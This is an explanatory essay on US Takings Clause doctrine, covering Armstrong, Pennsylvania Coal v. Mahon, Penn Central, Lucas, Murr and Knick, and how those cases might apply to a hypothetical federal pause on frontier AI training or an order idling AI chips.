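# US takings law, temporary moratoria and a federal pause on frontier AI

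## The Takings Clause and how a claim against the United States works

The Takings Clause is the last clause of the Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Eminent domain, the government's power to acquire property without the owner's consent, is older than the Constitution, and the clause requires the government to pay when it uses that power. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, divides takings cases by who sues. In direct condemnation, the government files the suit and so all but concedes that it owes something. In inverse condemnation, the government denies that it has taken anything, and the owner has to sue and prove that it has. A company that wanted compensation for a federal halt to its AI work would almost certainly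 have to bring an inverse condemnation claim.

Such a company's loss would depend on what the halt covered. Developers produce the most capable AI models by running enormous computations on specialized chips. *Compute* means those chips and the data centers that house them. *Frontier training* is the computation that produces a new model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. It produces a set of *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model, which a company can store and copy like any other file. Running a finished model for customers also takes compute, so companies have plenty of use for the chips even when nobody is training a new model.

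Under a hypothetical hardware order, the federal government would require private owners of AI chips to leave them idle for a fixed period, though the owners would keep title and possession. Under a hypothetical training pause, it would forbid frontier training for a fixed period but leave companies free to use their chips for other work. Whether the United States would have to pay for either order depends on law that judges developed mostly in disputes over land, and partly in disputes over coal mines and boats.

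### The purpose of the clause

The Supreme Court gave its best-known statement of what the clause is for in a case about unfinished navy boats. The government had hired the Rice Shipbuilding Corporation to build 11 navy personnel boats, on terms that let it claim the unfinished work if Rice defaulted. When Rice defaulted, the government took title to 10 hulls and the materials on hand, and moved them to naval shipyards out of state. Suppliers whom Rice had never paid held liens on this property under Maine law and could have had it attached to satisfy their bills. But nobody can enforce a lien against property of the United States, so the transfer made the liens worthless.

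In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the liens and owed their value. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the clause exists to keep the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that in fairness the public as a whole should carry.

Black did not use this principle as a test. Doing so would have turned a great deal of ordinary law into takings, since most regulation burdens some people more than others. He conceded that not every injury the government does to property is a taking, and he distinguished the suppliers' loss from the incidental effects of a valid regulation. The suppliers had lost the whole value of their liens, and the government had acquired the boats. Three dissenters, in an opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan, thought that even on those facts the liens' loss of value did not show that the government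 had taken them. An AI pause would fit Black's principle better than the facts of his case. A handful of companies would bear the cost of protecting everybody, but the government would not acquire any chips or models.

### From seizure to regulation

In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court applied the clause only to direct appropriation of property, and it did not regard rules that protected health and safety as takings. It began to change course in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). The company had sold the surface of a lot in 1878 but expressly kept the right to remove all the coal underneath. The buyers accepted the risk and waived any claim for damages. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which forbade mining anthracite in ways that would make houses, streets or public buildings sink. The Mahons sued to stop the company after it gave notice that it planned to mine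 under their house.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, conceded that government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every loss of value caused by a change in the law. Property may therefore be regulated to a certain extent, but "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking." The Kohler Act went too far because it made certain coal commercially impracticable to mine, which had very nearly the same effect as destroying the coal.

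Holmes had to explain why the Court had upheld other costly laws, and his reasons bear on any temporary halt. An earlier Pennsylvania law required mine owners to leave a pillar of coal along their boundaries. It protected miners, and the benefit each owner got from its neighbor's pillar made up for the coal it lost in its own, which Holmes called an "average reciprocity of advantage." The Court had upheld rent controls in Washington and New York because they responded to a temporary emergency and still gave landlords a reasonable return, though Holmes thought even these "went to the verge of the law."

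Justice Louis Brandeis dissented alone, and his dissent would be more useful to a defender of an AI pause than the majority opinion. Brandeis argued that a restriction that protects the public from danger is not a taking, because the state neither acquires the property nor uses it, and because the restriction has to end when the danger does. If mining released poisonous gas, he reasoned, no one would expect the state to buy the coal field before stopping the work. He also argued that Holmes should have compared the value of the coal that the act kept in the ground with the value of the whole property, rather than considering that coal alone. The Court later adopted this second argument as the parcel-as-a-whole rule, but its treatment of the argument from danger has been more complicated.

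### Three routes to a taking

Holmes left "too far" without a measure, and later cases have supplied several. As the Congressional Research Service lays them out, they amount to a sequence of questions:

1. Has the government seized, occupied or taken control of the property, or forced the owner to admit other people? If so, it has committed a physical taking and must pay, however small the intrusion. Cable equipment filling about one and a half cubic feet on the outside of a building was enough in 1982. So, in 2021, was a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year.
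2. If not, has a regulation removed all economically beneficial use of land? Under the total-loss rule of *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about beachfront lots, that is also a taking, unless existing limits on the owner's title already ruled out the use.
3. If the answer is still no, a court applies the *Penn Central* test, named for a 1978 dispute over an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. It weighs the economic impact of the rule, its interference with investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government action.

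Physical takings and total losses are per se takings, meaning that one fact establishes them and the court does no weighing. Courts apply a balancing test, which the Supreme Court has described as "essentially ad hoc," to nearly all other regulation. An owner therefore has good reason to describe an order as a seizure, while the government has good reason to describe it as a rule about use. Neither description settles the matter, but a good deal of money can depend on how a court classifies the order. The Court has also said it is inappropriate to treat precedents about physical occupation as controlling in cases about regulation, so an AI company challenging a regulation could not simply rely on the per se rule for physical takings.

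### Bringing the claim

Before proving a taking, the owner must show a property interest that the law recognizes, though it need not be land or even tangible. The suppliers' liens in *Armstrong* qualified, as did the trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), where a company had given the government confidential data on pesticides under a statutory promise of secrecy. That precedent would matter for model weights, which companies usually guard as secrets. The general prospects of a business are not protected in the same way. The Court held in 1945 that the government pays for the property it takes, "not more," and that the owner has to absorb indirect losses.

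The act that caused the loss must also be an authorized act of the government, because an official acting outside any authority does not commit the Treasury to pay. According to the ABA Journal, the Federal Circuit has held that even an unlawful order can count as authorized if officials issued it in good faith within their duties.

If the owner proves a taking by one of the three routes, the court sets the payment. The usual measure is fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It excludes what the Supreme Court once called an owner's "speculative schemes." Interest runs from the date of the taking. Owners generally can't recover indirect losses, but there are exceptions. When the government took over a laundry plant during the Second World War, the Court made it pay for the customers the business lost in the meantime as well as for the use of the plant.

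In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that once a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if it later repeals it. If a federal AI pause were a taking, an end date would therefore reduce what the United States owed but would not excuse it from paying. It is harder to determine whether a temporary ban is a taking at all.

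Sovereign immunity protects the United States from suits to which it has not consented. Congress gave its consent in the Tucker Act of 1887. The act now gives the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court for claims against the government, jurisdiction over any claim "founded either upon the Constitution" or on a federal statute, regulation or contract. The court can award money for a taking, but it generally cannot order officials to stop what they are doing. Appeals go only to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, after which the Supreme Court may choose to hear the case. A company with a large claim therefore could not choose among the regional courts, and Federal Circuit precedent would apply wherever its data centers were located.

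The U.S. Code requires an owner to file a claim within six years after it first accrues. The Federal Circuit treats this limit as jurisdictional, so a late claim fails even if the government never raises the point. Foreign owners may also sue if their own governments allow Americans to bring claims in their courts.

### Why the remedy is money

A company facing a pause would probably rather stop it than collect damages years later, but the Takings Clause will not ordinarily help it do so. The fullest modern explanation is in the Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019). The township had ordered all cemeteries to stay open to the public during daylight hours. Rose Mary Knick, who owned 90 acres with a small graveyard, objected to admitting strangers. A 1985 precedent barred her from bringing a federal takings claim against a local government until a state court had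 refused compensation. The Court overruled that precedent by five votes to four and held that the government violates the Clause as soon as it takes property without paying.

Chief Justice John Roberts explained why that does not let owners block unpaid takings in advance. Before the 1870s owners had no general right to sue for the value of what the government had taken, so a court that found a violation could only order the property returned. Then state courts began to allow suits for damages, and Congress passed the Tucker Act. Because owners can now recover money, they no longer need an injunction. Federal courts, Roberts wrote, "will not invalidate an otherwise lawful uncompensated taking" when a Tucker Act suit can give the owner complete relief. In *Mahon*, in 1922, the Court found that the Kohler Act went too far, so Pennsylvania could not use it to stop the mining. Today the act would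 probably stay in force, and the company would sue for the value of its coal.

The justices disagreed on the theory. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that payment is a condition of the power to take, and called the government's preferred approach a "sue me" reading of the clause. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, saw no violation until the government has both taken the property and refused to pay. But Thomas accepted that an injunction is unavailable where an adequate remedy in money exists, and an owner has even less ground for one under Kagan's reading. An AI company would therefore have to obey the order first and argue about compensation afterward. This also has a drawback for the government, because a pause could run its full course before anyone knew whether the government owed compensation.

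### Legality and compensation

Roberts's phrase "otherwise lawful" points to a different kind of lawsuit, in which a company could argue that no statute authorized the agency to issue the order, or that officials skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. If the company won, a court could set the order aside. With a takings claim, the company seeks only payment and the order stays in effect.

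For 25 years the Supreme Court blurred the line between takings and due process. In *Agins v. City of Tiburon* (1980), it suggested that a regulation is a taking if it does not substantially advance a legitimate state interest. Chevron relied on that test when Hawaii capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their service stations. It argued that the cap was a taking because it would not serve its stated purpose of controlling gasoline prices. Chevron won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005). The Court held that whether a law achieves its aim is a question for due process, which protects against arbitrary government. In a passage quoted by the Constitutional Law Reporter (2018), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that such an inquiry "has no proper place in the Court's takings jurisprudence." Property owners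 lost a favorite argument, but Barros (2006) suggested in *At Last, Some Clarity* that a clearer doctrine might in time help them more than the defeat had hurt.

After *Lingle*, the argument that a training pause would do nothing to reduce the danger from AI belongs in a challenge to the order's validity. A judge hearing the takings claim would assume that the pause was valid and ask who should pay for it. Holmes took the same approach in *Mahon*, writing that the Court was willing to assume Pennsylvania faced a real emergency and that the question was "upon whom the loss of the changes desired should fall." So a company might fail to convince any court that a pause was foolish or unauthorized and still collect compensation for it. If a court struck the order down within a few weeks, the company might never need to litigate whether those weeks had been a taking.

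## Penn Central: the office tower above Grand Central Terminal

The balancing test that courts apply to most regulations comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which a railroad company wanted to build an office tower above its station. The company lost, as have most owners who have relied on the test since.

### The landmark and the tower

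New York City's 1965 Landmarks Preservation Law allowed an 11-member commission to designate buildings at least 30 years old as landmarks. The owner of a landmark had to keep the exterior in good repair and get the commission's approval before altering it. In August 1967 the commission designated Grand Central Terminal, an eight-story station opened in 1913. Its owner, the Penn Central Transportation Company, had opposed the designation at the commission's hearing but did not challenge it in court.

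Penn Central was in poor financial shape and wanted more income from the site. In January 1968 it signed a 50-year lease with the developer UGP Properties, which was to build an office tower above the station. UGP promised $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterward. The tower would displace tenants paying about $700,000 to $1 million a year in net rent, so once finished it would have left Penn Central at least $2 million a year better off.

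The architect Marcel Breuer drew up two designs that both apparently complied with the zoning rules. The first put a 55-story tower on the station's roof and kept the facade. The second, at 53 stories, required tearing down part of the station, including the facade on 42nd Street. The commission heard more than 80 witnesses over four days of hearings and refused both. It wrote of the second design, "To protect a Landmark, one does not tear it down." It had more sympathy for the first, but concluded that a 55-story tower over a flamboyant Beaux-Arts facade was "nothing more than an aesthetic joke."

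In return, the city's zoning rules let landmark owners transfer the building rights they couldn't use to other lots nearby. Penn Central owned several hotels and office buildings around the station, and at least eight parcels could receive the rights. The New York courts found one or two of them suitable for new office towers. Serkin's *Penn Central take two* reports that 1.2 million square feet of these transferable development rights were still unused more than forty years later, when they were the subject of another takings suit. The complaint alleged that the government had wiped out their value by letting neighboring owners build more without buying the rights.

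### The decision

Penn Central sued without proposing a smaller tower. It won at trial, lost in two New York appeals courts and then lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, admitted that the Court had never developed a "set formula" for deciding when fairness requires the government to pay. He named three factors that courts still weigh, which are the regulation's economic impact on the owner, its interference with the owner's investment expectations and the character of the government's action. He did not say how much each should count.

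Justice William Rehnquist dissented, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice John Paul Stevens. Rehnquist thought the city had literally taken valuable rights and had to pay for them unless one of two exceptions applied. A government may forbid a use that endangers other people, but an office tower that met every safety and zoning rule endangered nobody. It may also restrict property broadly enough that each owner gains from the limits on its neighbors, which is why ordinary zoning is not a taking. But New York had singled out fewer than one in a thousand of its buildings as landmarks. Rehnquist wrote that if the city's whole population had shared the cost of preserving the station, each person would have paid cents per year.

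He would have sent the case back for a finding on whether the transferable rights were full payment. Brennan, writing for the majority, acknowledged that the rights might not have been just compensation if there had been a taking, but he counted them as a reduction in Penn Central's loss, and so as a reason to find no taking. A government designing an AI pause could try the same approach with tax relief or guaranteed purchases of computing time. These might weaken the companies' claims even if they fell well short of what the companies lost.

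### Economic impact

Courts measure economic impact by comparing the property's value with and without the restriction. The owner has to prove the difference, generally with appraisals or accounts. A large loss does not guarantee that the owner will win. Brennan cited earlier decisions in which the Court found no taking even though a zoning law cut one property's value by 75 percent and a ban on brickmaking cut another's by 87.5 percent. Courts also consider what the owner can still do with the property, and Penn Central could still run a station and rent out space in it.

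Penn Central failed to prove that the terminal was losing money. The statements it prepared for the lawsuit purported to show losses in 1969 and 1971, but a New York appeals court rejected them because the company had charged some of the railroad's expenses and taxes to its real estate business and had assigned no rental value to the vast space that the railroad itself occupied. The company also had not shown that it was unable to rent out more of the building. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the company had accepted that it could earn a "reasonable return" on the terminal, and Brennan relied heavily on that concession. A company that trains models and serves customers on the same chips would have a similar problem, because its measured loss would depend on how it divided costs and revenue between the two activities.

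The city conceded that Penn Central could seek relief later if changed circumstances made the terminal economically unviable.

### Investment-backed expectations

A court next considers what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested. The evidence includes the purchase date, the rules then in force, how the owner had been using the property, and how heavily the government already regulated the business. For Brennan, Penn Central's "primary expectation" was to keep using the building as it had for 65 years, as a station with offices and shops, and the landmark law did not interfere with that use. The original design had included a 20-story tower, and the builders had put columns in the foundation to support it, which was some evidence of a plan to build higher. But the commission had never ruled out a tower of that size, and Penn Central had never asked for one.

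An AI company would be better placed than Penn Central in one respect, because it would be defending what it already does with its chips, whereas Penn Central wanted to start something new. The government would probably answer that anyone in a dangerous or closely regulated business should expect new restrictions. The Ohio Supreme Court accepted a similar argument on April 29, 2026, in a case that the Inverse Condemnation blog describes among its posts on *Penn Central*. Ohio had temporarily shut down a company's injection wells, which pump waste fluid underground, after earthquakes. The court found no taking, because the company worked in a highly regulated field and had understood when it bought the property that more regulation might follow.

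Such knowledge does not always defeat a claim, since the Supreme Court has allowed owners to challenge rules that were already in force when they acquired their land. But in *Monsanto*, the pesticide case, the Court rejected part of the company's claim on expectations alone, because Monsanto had handed over some of its data when the law already allowed the government to use and disclose it. Courts disagree about whether failure on a single factor should generally be enough to end a case. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2019), which litigates for property owners, described a "deep split" on the point when it asked the Supreme Court to review a Federal Circuit decision. Under the government's view that one failure is enough, an owner would need a respectable showing on all three factors.

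### The character of the government action

Brennan wrote that a court will find a taking more readily when the government physically invades property than when it is "adjusting the benefits and burdens of economic life to promote the common good." His example was a 1946 case in which military aircraft flew so low over a chicken farm that the owner could no longer raise chickens there. The government had used the farmer's airspace for its own planes, whereas New York made no use of the space above Grand Central and only kept Penn Central from building there. By that distinction, an order forbidding frontier training would look much more like the landmark law than like the overflights, provided that officials did not use the chips themselves.

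Courts also consider whether the government has unfairly singled out an owner. Penn Central argued that landmark laws always single out owners, because they apply to scattered buildings and not to whole neighborhoods. Brennan replied that the city had acted under a comprehensive plan covering more than 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts, and that laws for the general welfare often burden some people more than others. A pause would affect only the few companies that do frontier training. The small number alone would not make it a taking if the rule applied to everyone doing the same work, but an order naming one company would be harder to defend.

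The purpose of a restriction also matters. Brennan reviewed several cases in which owners had lost an existing, lawful use without payment. Virginia had ordered the destruction of ornamental cedar trees carrying a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. Los Angeles had closed a brickyard, a New York town had in effect shut down a gravel pit, and the federal government had closed gold mines during the Second World War. Penn Central argued that these cases were about harmful uses. Brennan disagreed. He said they rested on policies that were expected to bring a widespread public benefit and that applied to all similar property. On his account, the government does not have to prove that an owner's use was harmful.

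Rehnquist insisted that it does. Yet his narrower rule might help defend an AI pause, because he also wrote that when the government forbids a dangerous use, it doesn't matter that only one owner bears the cost. A pause that Congress justified with evidence of serious danger would fit that exception far better than preserving a station did. The hard part would be persuading a court that the training itself was dangerous, not just that it might lead to danger later.

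### What counts as the whole property

Penn Central also argued that the airspace above the station was a separate piece of property and that the city had taken all of it. Accepting this argument would have made the balancing unnecessary. Brennan answered that takings law "does not divide a single parcel into discrete segments." A court has to look at the whole parcel, which here was the city tax block that the station occupied. Otherwise every height limit would be a taking of the air above it, and every rule requiring a yard would be a taking of the yard.

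In its comment on *Murr v. Wisconsin*, the Harvard Law Review explained the issue as a fraction, with the owner's loss as the numerator and the value of the relevant property as the denominator. A larger denominator makes the same loss look smaller. The Federalist Society's *Finding the Denominator in Regulatory Takings Cases* illustrates this with a ban on using one acre, which restricts all of a one-acre parcel but only 10 percent of a ten-acre parcel.

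In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court set out a method for choosing the denominator. The four Murr siblings owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River, one with a cabin and the other empty. Their parents had bought the lots separately in the 1960s and passed them on in 1994 and 1995. Because neither lot had an acre of buildable land and both now had the same owners, local rules treated them as merged. The siblings had hoped to sell the empty lot to pay for moving the cabin, but the rules barred them from selling it on its own.

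Their percentage loss depended almost entirely on the choice of denominator. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, gives the value of the empty lot as $410,000. The Murrs' own appraiser thought it would be worth $40,000 if nobody could build on it:

- Measured on the empty lot alone, the loss was $370,000 out of $410,000, or about 90 percent.
- Measured on both lots, it was $72,700 out of $771,000, or about 9 percent, because the government's appraiser valued the merged property at $698,300.

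The comparison is rough because these figures come from different appraisals and the $40,000 assumes a separate sale that the rules did not allow. Still, the Murrs had no serious argument with a 9 percent loss, and a 90 percent loss would at least have given them one.

By five votes to three, with Justice Neil Gorsuch not taking part, the Court held that the two lots were one property and that there had been no taking. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts should define the property by an owner's reasonable expectations, considering how state and local law treats the land, the land's physical characteristics, and whether the restricted land adds value to the rest. State and local law had merged the Murrs' lots, which lay side by side on steep land along a river that governments had long regulated. The merged property was worth $698,300, while the cabin lot and the unbuildable lot would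 have been worth only $413,000 together if valued separately.

Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, though the outcome did not trouble him. He would have used the lot lines drawn by state law in all but exceptional cases. He mainly objected that Kennedy's method lets the government count the reasonableness of its regulation twice, first to define the property more broadly and then to justify the burden on it. Kennedy's answer to the lot-line rule was that owners could redraw their lines when they saw a regulation coming.

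Kennedy's test is hard to apply to computer chips because he wrote it for land, and chips have no lot lines or terrain. A court would have to decide whether to compare an AI company's loss with the value of the affected chips, the data center around them or the whole business. The New York Court of Appeals had been willing to count income from Penn Central's nearby hotels and office buildings, but Brennan considered only the tax block. Owners also cannot divide their property by time, because in *Tahoe-Sierra*, the case about a 32-month building freeze at Lake Tahoe, the Court refused to treat the months of the freeze as a separate property.

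### How often owners win

*An empirical study of implicit takings* (Krier and Sterk, 2016) is the largest study of how takings claims fare in court. It covers more than 2,000 reported decisions by state and lower federal courts from 1979 through 2012, excluding cases in which the government openly used eminent domain. Krier and Sterk concluded that claims based on regulation "almost invariably fail." Owners won 30.3 to 33.3 percent of cases in which the government had harmed their land while providing a service, for instance by building a dam that flooded it. That is more than three times their success rate against regulation, which implies that regulatory claims succeeded at most about one time in ten.

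Some of Krier and Sterk's findings bear on a pause. Claimants almost never won on a drop in value alone, and the successful claims nearly always involved interference with an existing use. That is mildly encouraging for a company whose chips are in use when the order arrives. Moratoria were an exception to the pattern, and claims against them appeared to succeed relatively often, but the numbers were tiny. Courts found a taking in five moratorium cases, and higher courts reversed or vacated three of those rulings. Krier and Sterk also suggest that judges defer to regulators who answer to voters and are stricter with lower-level officials. They left federal decision makers out of that comparison, so it is only weak evidence of how a court would treat an act of Congress compared with an agency order.

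*Daunting Odds* (2025), a later study in the Mississippi Law Journal, found 366 regulatory takings decisions by federal appeals courts in the nearly fifty years since the test appeared. Owners won 24 of them, or 6.6 percent. Neither study gives the odds for any particular claim, since both leave out disputes that settled and include many weak claims. They also have little to do with computing equipment, because most regulatory takings cases concern land. Still, a company that had to rely on *Penn Central* would be relying on a test under which owners have usually lost.

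### The argument over replacing the test

Critics say the test is unpredictable and leaves owners without payment for real losses. *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings* (Blevins, 2025) reviews more than 200 state cases for the Pacific Legal Foundation and adopts Justice Clarence Thomas's description of the test as a "standardless standard." Richard Epstein, a law professor who has attacked the decision for decades, argues that when a regulation removes part of an owner's rights, the government has taken that part and should pay for it. Under his approach, New York would have owed Penn Central for the right to build above the station, however profitable the station remained. Under the Court's balancing test, the company received nothing, even though it lost at least $2 million a year in expected rent.

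An essay from the Civitas Institute traces the mistake to the Court's departure from *Armstrong*, the case of the unfinished navy boats. But Justice Black conceded in that case that not every injury to property is a taking, so it is weak support for a rule requiring payment whenever an owner loses something. Anyone defending such a rule would also have to answer Holmes's worry in *Mahon* about the cost of governing.

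Defenders reply that fairness in this area cannot be reduced to a formula. *Making Sense of Penn Central* points out that the fixed rules also produce odd results. A landlord who must accept a small piece of cable equipment is entitled to payment, while owners who lose much more from limits on use are not. Lawyers can also manipulate the rule for total losses by defining the property narrowly. *Making Sense of Penn Central* argues that the Court's attempt to build a more rule-based doctrine "plainly faltered" and balancing became central again. Eagle, whose article Kennedy cited in *Murr*, raises the possibility that the Court never meant to lay down objective tests and only wanted to give some protection to owners whom a change in the rules had treated unfairly. If so, critics are right that the doctrine is unpredictable but misunderstand what the Court was trying to do.

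In a separate dissent in *Murr*, Thomas called for a "fresh look" at regulatory takings, and he repeated the call in 2021 when the Court declined another case. He objects that the Court has never tried to ground the line of cases that began with *Mahon* in the original meaning of the Takings Clause. Owners who welcome his criticism may be taking a risk, because a return to the narrower rule that came before *Mahon* could abolish most regulatory takings claims instead of making them easier to win. An AI company without a claim of physical taking might then have no takings claim at all.

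By the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court had not agreed to revisit the test, despite several requests. A Michigan gym asked it to clarify or overrule *Penn Central*, in a petition listed on SCOTUSblog's page for *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan*. On March 2, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case of a California water district that had lost in the Federal Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports property owners, wrote in its note on *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026) that the lower court had classified the government's redirection of water as regulatory rather than physical, which greatly reduced the district's chance of being paid.

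Under a rule that survived *Knick*, an owner usually cannot bring a regulatory takings claim until officials have made a final decision about its property. In 2026 the Court agreed to hear a case on whether the same rule applies to claims of religious freedom. *SCOTUS Will Answer Whether Williamson County Final Decision Ripeness Governs Free Exercise* (2026), a post on the Inverse Condemnation blog, warns that the Court could exempt religious claims and leave the rule more firmly in place for property owners. If a federal pause allowed companies to apply for exemptions, the rule might require a company to apply and be refused before it could sue for compensation.

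## Lucas: the beachfront lots that lost all their value

The United States Supreme Court held in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that an owner who has lost every valuable use of land can avoid the balancing test of *Penn Central*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the rule for land, and he warned in the same opinion that owners of other kinds of property should expect less protection.

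### The lots and the building ban

In 1986 David Lucas, a developer, paid $975,000 for two lots on the Isle of Palms, a barrier island near Charleston. He planned to build single-family houses, as the owners next door had already done. The lots were about 300 feet from the beach and outside the zone where South Carolina then required a coastal permit. Two years later the state passed the Beachfront Management Act, which required the Coastal Council, a state agency, to draw a line based on 40 years of erosion and banned new houses on the seaward side. Both lots were on that side. Lucas could still build a small deck or a walkway up to six feet wide, but the law allowed no exceptions for houses.

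Lucas sued for compensation without disputing that the law was valid. The trial court found that the ban had made his lots "valueless" and awarded him $1,232,387.50. The state supreme court reversed. Lucas had not contested the legislature's findings that new building near the dunes threatened the beaches, and the court held that a state may prevent serious public harm without compensating the owner, however large the loss.

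Lucas is the leading case on total loss, but four of the nine justices doubted the finding that the lots had no value. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in dissent that Lucas could still swim, picnic, camp or live in a trailer there, or sell the land to someone who wanted to be near the ocean without a house. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, called the finding "curious." Justice John Paul Stevens thought the land "far from 'valueless,'" and Justice David Souter wanted to dismiss the case because the Court could not review the point. The majority accepted the finding because South Carolina had not challenged it when opposing Supreme Court review. A federal government defending an AI pause would probably challenge a similar finding.

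### The total-loss rule

The United States Supreme Court ruled for Lucas. Scalia wrote that owners of real property suffer a taking when they must give up "all economically beneficial uses in the name of the common good" and leave the property "economically idle."

Scalia admitted that the Court had never explained the rule, and he suggested several reasons for it. For the owner, losing every use of land is much like having the government seize it. Such an owner is also unlikely to get an equal benefit from the limits on everyone else. Total losses are rare, so paying for them would not make governing impossible, which was Holmes's worry in *Mahon*. Finally, a law that makes owners leave land in its natural state may be a way for the government to get a nature reserve without buying one. This last reason would not help AI companies much, because idle chips provide nothing that the government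 would otherwise have had to buy.

Kennedy did not join Scalia's opinion. He would have asked, even after a total loss, whether the law defeated the owner's reasonable expectations.

### Why a 95 percent loss is not enough

Stevens called the rule "wholly arbitrary" because an owner who loses 95 percent of a property's value recovers nothing, while an owner who loses 100 percent recovers everything. Scalia answered in a footnote that the first owner can't use the total-loss rule but might still win under *Penn Central*, where the size of the loss counts heavily. He conceded that some of these owners would get nothing, but thought this no stranger than the law on new highways. The government pays in full for the land it builds on, but pays nothing to a neighbor whose property loses 95 percent of its value because of the road.

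In practice the threshold is slightly below a 100 percent loss of value. *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas* (Brown and Merriam, 2017) discusses *Lost Tree Village Corp. v. United States*, in which the Federal Circuit found a total taking in 2015 after a developer lost 99.4 percent of a plot's value. The remaining value did not come from any economic use of the land. The government argued that any remaining value should defeat the claim, but the court found this circular. Speculators would pay something for worthless land for the chance of winning a takings suit, and the price they paid would then defeat the suit.

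Brown and Merriam also describe a disagreement about whether the owner must lose all value or only all use. The Supreme Court's later opinions refer to the complete elimination of value, while some lower courts have asked whether any economically viable use remains. The difference would matter for anything that an order left idle but the owner could still sell. Firestone explains in *Temporary Moratoria and Regulatory Takings Jurisprudence After Tahoe-Sierra* that the total-loss rule does not cover a temporary building ban if the owner keeps some future interest in the land.

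### The older cases on harmful uses

South Carolina relied on a line of decisions that began with *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Kansas had outlawed the manufacture of alcohol, which shut down a brewery that had been lawful when its owner built it. The Court held that a ban on using property in ways that the legislature validly declares harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking. It reached similar results in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), about the Los Angeles brickyard, and *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), about Virginia's diseased cedar trees. In *Miller*, the Court said it did not need to decide whether the trees were a nuisance under the common law, the rules judges have developed through their decisions.

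Scalia left these cases standing but rejected South Carolina's reading of them. He thought preventing harm and providing a benefit were often two descriptions of the same law. A ban on beachfront houses both protects the coast from damage and gives the public a nature preserve. If a state could avoid payment by describing its law as preventing harm, he wrote, the test would be "whether the legislature has a stupid staff." He added that none of the earlier owners had claimed to lose the whole value of their land. The brewery's owner could use the building for something else, and the brickyard's owner could still dig clay.

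Blackmun replied that the outcome in those cases had depended on whether the public interest was strong enough to justify the ban, never on whether some valuable use remained. Stevens warned that under the new rule a state might have to pay if it outlawed asbestos, cigarettes or concealable firearms.

Scalia partly answered Stevens in another footnote. He wrote that "perhaps" a general criminal law that destroys the value of some land without being aimed at land, such as the Kansas ban on making alcohol, can never be a compensable taking. A ban on frontier training would resemble the Kansas law more than the South Carolina one, since it would forbid an activity wherever it took place. That would help the government if a data center's owner claimed that a pause had made the site worthless, though a tentative remark in a footnote is weak authority.

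The older cases also remain useful to the government whenever a loss is less than total. Brennan relied on them in *Penn Central*, and *Lucas* does not prevent a court from doing the same.

### Background principles

When a regulation takes away all of a property's value, the government can avoid paying only if the owner never had the right to the forbidden use. Scalia wrote that the limit must "inhere in the title itself," meaning that background principles of state property and nuisance law already forbid the use. A nuisance is, roughly, a use of property that unreasonably harms the neighbors or the public. Without paying, the government can therefore forbid only what a court could already have forbidden in a suit by a neighbor or the state.

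He gave two examples. The owner of a lakebed has no claim when officials refuse a permit for landfill that would flood other people's land, and a power company has no claim when it has to remove a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. A footnote adds another exception for emergencies, when officials destroy property to keep a fire from spreading or to prevent other "grave threats" to people and their property.

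The case then went back to South Carolina for the state to look for a principle that would have stopped Lucas from building. In *Lucas v. SC Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court of South Carolina reported that neither the agency nor the court itself had found one. By then the legislature had amended the act to allow special permits, so Lucas might still be able to build. The court therefore treated his loss as a temporary taking, running from the passage of the 1988 act to the court's order of November 20, 1992. It sent the case to the trial judge to work out Lucas's actual damages and did not prescribe a method.

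The state settled by buying the lots and soon sold them to a developer. When the economist William Fischel visited in March 2000, a house of about 5,000 square feet stood on one lot and the other was still empty. *A Photographic Update on Lucas v South Carolina Coastal Council* (Fischel, 2000) reports that, according to the lawyer who handled the sale, state officials had urged him to apply for a permit for the largest possible house so that the state would get a better price. This suggests that the state cared less about keeping the lots empty once it had to pay for them, though it does not prove that building there was safe. A federal government that expected a large bill might likewise end an AI pause early.

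### Whether a new danger can be an old nuisance

Stevens objected that the exception froze the common law and kept legislatures from acting on what society had learned. Scalia's opinion is more flexible than that. He acknowledged that changed circumstances or new knowledge can make a once-permissible use a nuisance. In his own example, a nuclear plant is found to sit on an earthquake fault, and the rule against endangering neighbors existed long before that discovery. The government could similarly argue that researchers had discovered a way in which frontier training breaks a long-standing rule.

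The government would have to prove the claim in court. Scalia wrote that a state cannot win just by citing its legislature's declaration that a use is against the public interest. Judges have to consider how much harm the use threatens, how valuable it is to society, and how easily the owner, the government or the neighbors could avoid the harm. If other owners in the same position may continue the use, that is evidence it is not a nuisance. Scalia also referred to state law, so a federal pause might face different nuisance rules in different states.

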